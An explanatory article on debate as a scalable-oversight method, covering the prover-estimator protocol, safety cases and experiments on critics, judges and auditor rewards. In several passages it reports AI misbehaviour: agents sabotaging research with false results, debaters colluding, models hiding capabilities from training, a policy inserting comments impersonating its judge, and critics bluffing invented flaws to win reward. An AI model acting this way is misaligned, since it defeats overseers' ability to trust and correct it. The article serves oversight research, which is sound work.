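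In a standard example, $x$ is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater would have to locate a factor to say which. Choosing an interval at random each round amounts to guessing a factor out of all the numbers up to $x$. So the dishonest debater wins even though both debaters can be sure that the argument fails.

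This problem affects the honest side of any protocol in which a model must show a judge the decisive flaw. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it also threatens other ways of using AI to supervise AI, including constitutional AI, in which a model critiques outputs against written principles. Models may be better at producing evidence for a claim than against it. In the approval-rate game, $\Delta_g$ stays small for exactly the answers that training favours.

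### The prover-estimator protocol

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the second debater an easier job. The prover, Alice, argues for an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and never has to find the flaw.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is. Alice earns a small opening reward that tends to be larger when the two agree.
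2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. The estimate may depend on whether the earlier subclaims hold.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice breaks it up and Bob estimates the pieces. If the new estimates show that his earlier one was off in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses the same amount. If they point the other way, she loses. She scores nothing if she said "about right".
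6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides directly whether the last remaining claim is true, and this verdict settles the final score.

The stakes grow by a constant factor of more than two each round.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 20 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to choose one to attack, and would pick a true one 19 times out of 20. Here he can give the first subclaim a 95% chance of being true. If Alice says that this is too low and the judge checks the subclaim, she gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. Because his estimates can depend on one another, Bob can also express certainty that the argument fails somewhere by putting the twentieth subclaim at 0% if the first 19 hold.

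An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob lies about the main claim, he can keep his estimates consistent for a while by lying about the subclaims too. Eventually he either tells the truth about a subclaim, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or reaches a claim that the judge checks. Either way, Alice wins that round. If the stakes triple each round, she can lose 1, 3 and 9, a total of 13, and still finish ahead by winning the next round, which is worth 27.

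This only works if Bob can't build a large lie out of small errors in many subclaims, so the protocol needs an assumption called stability. An argument is $(\epsilon,\rho)$-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than $\epsilon$ changes the conclusion's probability by less than $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is below 1, so that errors shrink as they reach the conclusion. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, lowering each step from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion to about 90%, so the chain is unstable. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority of eleven independent pieces of evidence to hold, lowering each one from 100% to 90% leaves the conclusion at 99.97%.

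Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, there is a Bob who holds her average winnings down using computing power comparable to hers. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but not less safe. However, the paper's way of building stable arguments relies on many independent pieces of evidence for each claim, and the protocol doesn't check that they are independent. If they share a hidden source of error, the safety guarantee can fail too.

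The protocol also gives a stronger training signal. In a plain recursive debate about a problem of size $n$ whose full argument has $n^c$ steps, Bob may need about $n^c$ debates to catch one flaw if he picks subclaims at random. The new protocol needs on the order of $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 2$, that is roughly a thousand debates instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

A trained language model could break several of the assumptions behind these results. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs access to the true answers, so it can't serve as a training method, and ordinary training may not find him. The bound on his effort also contains the factor $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty, so Alice can use only a few per round. The results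 also require Alice and Bob to have similar abilities. The main result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. In practice this probably means training Bob for many steps for each step of Alice's training. An attempt to train language models under the protocol failed.

In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Her original question was how to tell a certain kind of honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore some true ones. She read the stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all of its steps to be correct. That is a severe restriction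 for mathematics and software, where a single bad line can ruin the result. Barnes had some hope that such cases are rare in practice, or that debaters can learn to build arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with the comment, and a year later told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution.

### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The paper argues that debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a reward that matches what people want, if combined with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human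 input.

Exploration guarantees assure that training tries out enough of the model's possible behaviour. A policy can't learn from a winning objection that it never makes, and a capable model might avoid some strategies on purpose so that training never reinforces them. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies incentives for agents like this, in a framework where an agent can conceal a capability but can't fake one that it lacks. Applied to a debate, this means that a flaw the critic demonstrates is strong evidence of a problem, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The paper also analyses coupling agents' rewards so that they compete, as in a zero-sum debate.

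Good human input means that people answer the last, narrow questions correctly, or at least without errors that all lean the same way. A commenter under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Because Alice chooses the subclaims, she could steer every debate towards gloomy subclaims, and Bob would then lose for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving accepted that systematic bias can break the safety argument before debate training begins. He noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is worrying if AI systems propose such schemes and people judge them.

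The sketch also requires that, after the first round of training, the agent is good at the debate game and that good play implies it is mostly honest. Training must continue during deployment so that the agent's honesty doesn't drift, which means the critic and the judge must stay in use on at least a sample of real work. The deployment must also tolerate some errors, so the argument doesn't cover settings where one false approval could be catastrophic.

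### Irving and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this kind of programme can succeed at all. He and Irving argued about it for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, are more or less incapable of aligning superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate.

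Two objections in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* apply to debate. The first is that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Coordination would be easy for two debaters with the same weights, since each could predict what the other would do. Zero-sum training discourages this, because a debater that exposes its partner wins the round. But it only has this effect if debaters actually expose each other during training, and nobody yet has the exploration guarantees to ensure that they do. The second objection is that human raters make systematic errors, and a system trained on their feedback learns those errors too.

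Irving concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently write down a proof, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work reliably for a model with superhuman abilities. He expects superintelligence within two or three years and thinks AI development should already have slowed down. He also does not trust good behaviour to carry over from today's models, and recalls disagreeing about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as early as 2018 or 2019.

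Unlike Yudkowsky, he treats these as research problems that people might solve in time. He thinks the leading companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, although he calls it dicey. Resolution plans to look for protocols that avoid the known obstacles and to automate much of that work, since a computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge an open-ended argument. The plan's weakness is that a proof covers only the model of debate it assumes. The 2018 theorem was correct, but it assumed unlimited computing power, which hid the obfuscated arguments problem until experiments with people revealed it. Yudkowsky's pessimism rests largely on how systems far more capable than today's would behave, which no current experiment can test directly. A developer who wants a critic to catch gamed code or mathematics this year can test the judge's verdicts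 against known answers without settling that dispute first.

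## Testing a protocol before training on it

The cheapest way to test a debate protocol is to run each model once in its role on problems with known answers and measure whether the critic improves the judge's verdicts. This costs tens of dollars with small models. A more expensive test imitates training by sampling many answers to each question and favouring those the judge scores highly.

### Comparing the critic with the judge

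In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a debate protocol on five pairs of models without training the models on it. In each pair, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, which uses hidden tests to check each program. The other two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

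The proposer wrote an answer, and the critic, which was free to agree, gave an opening verdict with reasons. Both then made rebuttal speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The main comparison was consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer unopposed. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's opening verdict.

Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right answers and how well it handles wrong ones. It uses the same four counts as the Matthews correlation coefficient:

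$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

If 61% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge does its own checking, without and with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | +14.0 points | 94%, 97% |
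| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | +14.0 points | 78%, 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | +15.7 points | 98%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | +1.4 points | 67%, 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.2 points | 61%, 25% |

(The critics' scores follow from the reported shares of each kind of critic verdict. A point is a hundredth of macro-F1.)

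Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The smaller gpt-oss model, judging alone, already did better than its larger critic, so it had little to gain from the critiques. A more obvious predictor, whether a debater is better at checking answers than at producing them, failed because this was true of all five debaters, including the two whose critiques made no measurable difference.

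The gain also depends on how good the judge already is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the judge's score on answers alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The score after a debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3. Simplifying the original judge's prompt was enough to cut the gain to 7.3 points. Under the first prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program itself, which made it less accurate when there was no critic. A developer should improve the judge's prompt before running this test, because a badly prompted judge makes a critic look more useful than it is.

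### Which approvals changed

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making the judge less likely to approve wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, it cut false approvals as a share of all verdicts by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge approved about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate.

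However, consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because judges who hear only a defence of an answer are more likely to approve it. In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge typically reads only the answer, and debate's results against that baseline are less consistent.

| False approvals, as a share of all verdicts | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
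|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 19.2% | 18.5% |

The Claude critic increased false approvals. Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected many correct solutions to puzzles that it couldn't solve itself. The critic's endorsement raised Opus's approval rate by 33 points for right answers and by about 8 points for wrong ones. This still strengthens the incentive to be honest, but it doesn't help a developer who only wants fewer false approvals.

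In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added three pairings on mathematics, where the choice of baseline matters even more. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after a debate, 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 when it read only the answer. Debate scored higher than consultancy only because the critic undid the harm from the one-sided defence.

Rebuttals had almost no effect in the original experiments. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the verdict was the same with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. In the weakest pair, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, without making the verdicts more accurate overall.

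### Checking or repeating

A better critic is not much use if the judge ignores it, and could be dangerous if the judge believes every critique. To see how judges used the critiques, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether they had done any checking of their own. With a critique, the judges in the three successful pairs checked almost every time, while those in the other two pairs checked much less often than they did without one.

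In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge produced a table that wrongly listed 0 as a special case in the program, then approved the program with 99% confidence. In a debate between the larger Qwen models, the critic argued that a program's test for impossible inputs was too lenient. The judge rederived the correct limit, made up a new input, traced the program on it and found the error.

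Despite such examples, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges in the successful pairs were probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them much of the time, even though they had been told to verify. In the later post, the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases that it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because problems that fool a critic are likely to fool a judge too. But the judges in the successful pairs also ended up within 3 points of their critics' scores, as they would if they simply copied the critics' answers.

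A judge that copies a good critic does no harm in a one-off test, but in training, where the critic is rewarded for rejections, copying would recreate the problem of the judge that accepts any critique. The AI reviewer's labels are also weak evidence, since nobody checked a sample of them by hand. A more direct test is to compare the judge's accuracy on outputs where the critic is right with its accuracy on outputs where the critic is wrong, which requires only the answer key.

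### Running the comparison on a new task

Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample of the task they care about, and to use debate only where that advantage exists. In practice this could involve four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred outputs from the policy, with a reference judgment for each and plenty of wrong ones among them.
2. Ask the judge for a verdict on each output alone, and ask the critic for its own verdict.
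3. Compare the two scores. If the critic isn't ahead, try a better critic before trying more rounds of argument.
4. Show the judge the critiques and measure its false approvals again, with a separate figure for the outputs that the critic got wrong.

For the larger Qwen pair, the critiques and verdicts on all 976 programs cost about $21, or $58 with full debates, not counting the cost of generating the programs. A sample of 120 problems is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for the Gemini pair's 14-point gain on the puzzles ran from 6 to 23 points.

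Errors in the answer key can ruin the comparison. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false approval rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge read only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark. An automated review found flaws in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and tests that no correct program could pass. When both debaters correctly defend a good program and the judge approves it, a faulty test makes that approval count as false.

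The rule that the critic must beat the judge is based on only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models.

The critic was also cooperative and could agree with the proposer. A commenter on the post said the arrangement sounded less like adversarial debate than a "scaffolded grader". A critic trained to win might behave quite differently. Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and so might miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and planned to test mixed families. While the question remains open, a developer should try at least one critic from another family.

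### The best-of-n tree

Running each role once shows how the judge handles the starting policy's ordinary mistakes, but training would search for mistakes that the judge scores highly. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated that search in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) by applying best-of-n sampling to both the proposer and the critic.

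Their method starts from a fixed pool of $N$ answers to one question, ranked from 1 for the answer with the lowest judge score to $N$ for the highest. If best-of-n makes its $n$ draws from this pool, with repeats allowed, the probability that it keeps the answer of rank $r$ is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw outranks this answer. The second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below it, because in those cases the answer was never drawn.

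With 50 answers and $n = 10$, the top answer wins with probability $1 - (49/50)^{10}$, or about 18%. The second-best answer wins about 15% of the time, and the top ten together win 89% of the time. At $n = 1$, each answer has a 2% chance, so a wrong answer that the judge ranks first is about nine times as likely to win at $n = 10$. Summing $P(r)$ over the correct answers gives the policy's accuracy at any $n$, so a developer can vary the optimisation pressure without generating anything new.

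With a critic, the selection is nested:

1. The proposer writes 50 answers to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each answer.
2. The judge reads each answer with each of its critiques and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The probability that the judge gives to "yes", as a share of the total for both words, is the score.
3. For each answer, the formula assigns probabilities to the critiques, with the ranking reversed so that the most damaging critique is the likeliest. The average score under these probabilities is the answer's value. The number of draws here, $m$, sets how hard the critic is optimised.
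4. The formula then assigns probabilities to the answers, ranked by value, with $n$ setting how hard the proposer is optimised.

One wrong program in the experiment scored 0.59 after a weak critique and 0.0 after a strong one. Suppose 10 of its 50 critiques had been strong and the rest weak. At $m = 1$ its value would be 0.47. At $m = 10$ the chance of drawing no strong critique is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, so its value would fall to 0.06. A correct program with a value of 0.3 at both settings would rank below the wrong one at $m = 1$ and above it once the critic was optimised at $m = 10$.

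Each critique then gets 20 rebuttals, which brings the full tree to about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, these calls cost around $500 a question, and the judge added about $3, for a total of roughly $14,000 across all 28 questions. Without rebuttals, a question takes only 2,550 calls, which would cost about $25 at the same price per call.

### What selection did to the answers

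The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2; and miniF2F-Lean, in which a model writes mathematical proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so there was room to improve. The main judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

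When the judge alone selected answers on LiveCodeBench, the scores it gave rose as $n$ went from 1 to 20, but accuracy fell. On ARC-AGI-1, selection by the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding a critic on LiveCodeBench and Lean lowered the proposer's scores but raised its accuracy. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, giving the proposer an equivalent allowance of thinking tokens instead of a debate also improved its answers, but debate improved them more, so the extra text does not fully explain debate's advantage there. On Lean, extra thinking did better than debate.

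Optimising the critic did not clearly improve accuracy further on any of the three tasks. On LiveCodeBench, its effect varied between questions, largely depending on whether the critic could find an input on which the program failed. For five questions, stronger selection favoured critiques that included such an input. On another question, even the best critiques didn't include one, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy.

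A winning counterexample may also contain mistakes. The program that scored 0.0 used a formula for the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree. The winning critique applied the formula to a tree with two branches of length one, where it gives 6, and gave the correct value as 4. It is actually 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the program fails, but the judge accepted its faulty arithmetic as proof.

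The null result for optimising the critic is less discouraging than it sounds, because at $m = 1$ the method already removes much of the noise by averaging the judge's scores over all 50 critiques of an answer. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging over extra critiques had a large effect, while using them to pick the most damaging one had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that generates one critique per answer gets no such averaging, so its unoptimised critic would be a noisier guide than the one in this test. The estimates also get noisier as $m$ rises, because they depend on fewer critiques, so the test could have missed a small gain.

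### Why the two studies differ on rebuttals

Rebuttals improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 in the best-of-n test, but Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit on similar tasks. On Lean, rebuttals lowered accuracy and made the judge more favourable to the proposer.

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Elasky and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Arcadia Alignment used the judge's scores to choose between 50 answers to the same question. A rebuttal that raises a correct answer's score from 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't change the verdict, but it can rank that answer above a wrong one with a score of 0.7.

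The critics also gave the proposer different things to answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic think first and agree if it found nothing wrong. Arcadia Alignment turned off the models' private reasoning to save money and told the critic never to concede. Its critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before reaching a real flaw, if there was one. This gives a rebuttal more to correct.

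The type of judge may also matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that a rebuttal helped only when the judge was weakened, partly by removing its reasoning. Arcadia Alignment's judge normally replied with a single word. However, letting it reason on LiveCodeBench hardly changed the results with a critic, so its lack of reasoning can't be the main explanation there.

The harm on Lean probably has a different cause. The proposer spoke last, and its prompt forbade it to admit an error. A judge can follow a program on a small input, but it has trouble predicting whether Lean will accept a step, so a confident defence of a broken proof is hard to refute. If that is right, a developer should run the proof checker instead of adding a rebuttal, and should expect similar harm on other tasks where the judge can't check the defence.

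### What a test without training misses

Arcadia Alignment regards success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a critic that is useless at the start could become useful as it trains. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to change the critic or the judge, but it doesn't prove that training would fail.

The results also don't reliably show whether the critic needs training. A prompted critic was enough to fix answer selection here, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic that stayed frozen while the policy trained did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that best-of-n applies much less optimization pressure than training does. It moves a policy by a KL divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 at $n = 10$ and about 10 at $n = 60{,}000$, the largest $n$ that Gao and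 colleagues tried.

Best-of-n testing is weakest at revealing tricks that work on every question. Suppose the starting policy produces a phrase that fools the judge once in 10,000 answers. The 28 questions with 50 answers each would have about a 13% chance of containing it at least once. If it appeared, selection would favour it on that question only, because best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. A training run that drew 100,000 answers would produce the phrase about ten times, and each reward would make it more likely on all other questions too. In the training experiment at Google DeepMind, a policy without a critic learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, which eventually appeared in almost all of its answers.

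## Rewarding the auditor for real failures

During training, an auditor learns whatever behaviour its reward favours, even if its prompt specifies something else. A developer can base that reward on the judge's verdict, an outside check, a disagreement between two reward models, a known answer or a human ruling. In the table, $r$ is the share of the judge's votes approving an answer, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two reward models' scores for an output.

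| Basis of the reward | Formula | What the auditor learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | $1-r$ | Make the judge reject answers, whether or not they are wrong |
| Validator | 1 if the validator confirms the objection, otherwise 0 | Find flaws that the validator can check |
| Disagreement between reward models | $R_1-\lambda R_2$, provided $R_1$ is high | Write outputs that one model likes and the other dislikes |
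| Known answer | 1 if the auditor's verdict is correct, otherwise 0 | Tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Human ruling | $+1$ for a confirmed failure, $-c$ for a false alarm, 0 for silence | Flag outputs that are likely enough to be failures |

### Paying for the judge's verdict

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used the first of these rewards. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If it approved the answer six times, the policy earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. This reward needs no answer key, validator or human reviewer. However, the critic earns as much for a false objection that persuades the judge as for a true one.

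Prompting did little to change this. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure in that role. Another prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. By then, both prompts had led to the same mixture of real objections and nitpicking.

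Suppose, for example, that the judge rejects a correct answer 5% of the time when the critic concedes and 20% of the time when the critic invents a flaw. A critic that receives a reward of 1 for each rejection then averages 0.05 by conceding and 0.20 by inventing a flaw. On a wrong answer, the reward favours real flaws over invented ones only if the judge finds the real ones more convincing. Critics trained on the same reward with a weakened judge mostly bluffed.

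A developer could add a bonus $b$ for objections that a validator confirms. Suppose a subtle real error persuades the judge 30% of the time and passes validation 90% of the time, while a bluff persuades the judge half the time and never passes. Reporting the real error then has the higher expected reward if $0.3+0.9b>0.5$, which requires a bonus above about 0.22. But when the answer is correct, there is no real error to report, so the bonus has no effect and bluffing still has a higher expected reward than conceding.

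Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them would fix this. If $v$ is 1 for a confirmed objection and 0 otherwise, then under a reward of $v(1-r)$, persuasion helps the auditor only when the objection is confirmed. A bluff gets zero reward, the same as a concession, and a small penalty for unconfirmed objections would make bluffing worse than conceding.

### The flagging threshold

The right size for such a penalty depends on how sure the auditor should be before it speaks up. Suppose a careful reviewer rules on every flag, and the auditor earns $+1$ for a confirmed failure, $-c$ for a false alarm and 0 for silence. If an output has probability $p$ of being a failure, flagging it earns on average

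$$p-c(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At $c=0.25$, flagging has a positive expected reward when the chance of a real failure is above 20%. At $c=3$, the threshold is 75%. A low penalty makes sense if a flag only sends the output to a reviewer, and a high one if a flag automatically removes the policy's reward. The auditor in the earlier example, with 180 correct flags and 490 false alarms, would get a total reward of 57.5 at $c=0.25$ and $-1{,}290$ at $c=3$. Under the higher penalty, training would push it to drop all but its most confident flags.

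These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. But the auditor is rewarded when the reviewer agrees with it, so a poor reviewer can ruin the incentive. If reviewers uphold only 35% of correct flags and no false ones, an auditor that is certain of a failure still has only a 35% chance of confirmation. Flagging is still worthwhile at $c=0.25$, but at $c=3$ the auditor does best by never flagging anything. Raters working quickly in the study by Wen and colleagues rejected only about 35% of one trained model's wrong answers, although they would probably do better with an objection that pointed to the error.

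The scheme also doesn't penalise missed failures, beyond the loss of a possible $+1$. A developer still needs reference judgments on some of the outputs the auditor let through.

### Human rulings on a sample

People can't rule on every flag in a long training run. They can check a random 5% of flags, and the developer can multiply the payoffs by 20 and give unchecked flags a reward of 0. The expected reward stays the same:

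$$0.05\times\big[20p-20c(1-p)\big]=p-c(1-p).$$

At $c=0.25$, a confirmed failure now earns 20 and a false alarm loses 5. The threshold is still 20%, but for a flag with an even chance of being right, the variance of the reward rises from 0.39 to about 10.5. Training therefore needs about 27 times as many flags to estimate the average reward equally well. Since people check one flag in 20, they check about a third more flags in total than if they checked every flag in a smaller batch.

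So sampling doesn't reduce the human work needed for a given amount of learning. But it spreads the rulings over many more outputs and the whole training run, and the auditor can't predict which flags people will check.

The multiplication by 20 matters only if the auditor has other sources of reward. If human rulings were the only source, the threshold would be the same without the multiplication, because the auditor earns 0 for staying silent either way. But if the auditor can also earn up to 1 by persuading the judge, a confirmed failure worth only 0.05 on average would have little influence.

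Reviewers must check a random sample of flags, because picking the most doubtful ones would make the auditor look worse than it is. A developer can still check some kinds of flag more often than others if it divides each payoff by that flag's chance of selection.

### The RLAC algorithm

A validator can rule on every objection if each one is specific enough to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, a training method based on this principle. A preliminary version, *RLAC* (2025), had the same algorithm and main results.

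An output such as a biography has to meet many requirements, since each fact in it should be true. Let $R(s,a,k)$ be 1 if the output $a$, written for the prompt $s$, meets requirement $k$, and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if the smallest of these values is 1. Checking every requirement would settle the matter, but this is expensive for a long biography and impossible for a program that must handle unlimited inputs. RLAC instead trains a critic to guess which requirement the output fails:

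$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,k)\big]$$

If the critic always found a failure when there was one, this would be equivalent to checking everything. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The generator writes several outputs for each prompt, ten for biographies or eight for programs.
2. The critic reads each output and names one flaw that the validator can check.
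3. The validator rules on it. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0.
4. The method pairs outputs that passed with outputs that failed on the same prompt, and trains the generator to prefer those that passed.
5. The critic writes several objections to the same output, four for biographies or two for programs. The method pairs confirmed objections with unconfirmed ones and trains the critic to prefer the confirmed ones.
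6. The next round starts with both updated models.

Both updates use direct preference optimisation. For a preferred output $a^+$ and a rejected output $a^-$, the generator $\pi$ trains to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. The critic's formula is the same, with objections in place of outputs. If all the outputs for a prompt pass, or all of them fail, there is no pair and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

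The critic must always raise an objection, and it receives no penalty for a false one, only missing the reward that a true one would have earned. This means $c$ is 0 in the flagging threshold. That is reasonable here because a validator checks every objection, so a false one wastes a check but doesn't reduce the generator's reward.

### How the validators work

For biographies, the critic gives the number of a sentence and states the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first tests whether the sentence makes that claim. Without this test, the critic could win by reporting an error the biography doesn't contain. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia using part of FactScore, an automatic method for measuring factual accuracy.

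For programs, the critic supplies only an input on which it expects the program to fail. The validator runs a reference solution on the input, then the generator's program, and compares the outputs. If the reference solution can't handle the input, the objection is invalid. Taking the correct output from the reference solution rather than the critic avoids a problem in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n test, where the judge accepted a critic's faulty arithmetic along with its valid counterexample.

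The dataset had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues generated them with a language model and kept those that passed the dataset's tests. If the tests missed an error in a reference solution, the validator could still confirm a false objection.

In one example, a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud stated that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The untrained critic objected to the description of Wadud as a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic picked out the claim about the mosque and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

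### RLAC's results

Wu and colleagues trained the generator on 120 biography topics and tested it on another 50. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every fact, and with training on a fixed reward model called ArmoRM. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
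|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored 0.889 on FactScore, the share of stated facts that are correct, compared with 0.867 for FactTune-FS, and used 5.7 times fewer checks. Its biographies contained fewer errors but also slightly fewer correct facts, so part of its lead comes from including fewer facts.

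The saving grows with the length of the text. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts and a four-sentence one about 17, but the critic raises four objections either way. For four-sentence biographies, RLAC used 4.4 times fewer checks. In a test on medical topics with a smaller model, it scored 0.955 against 0.945 and used 6.8 times fewer checks. These counts leave out the computation needed to train and run the critic.

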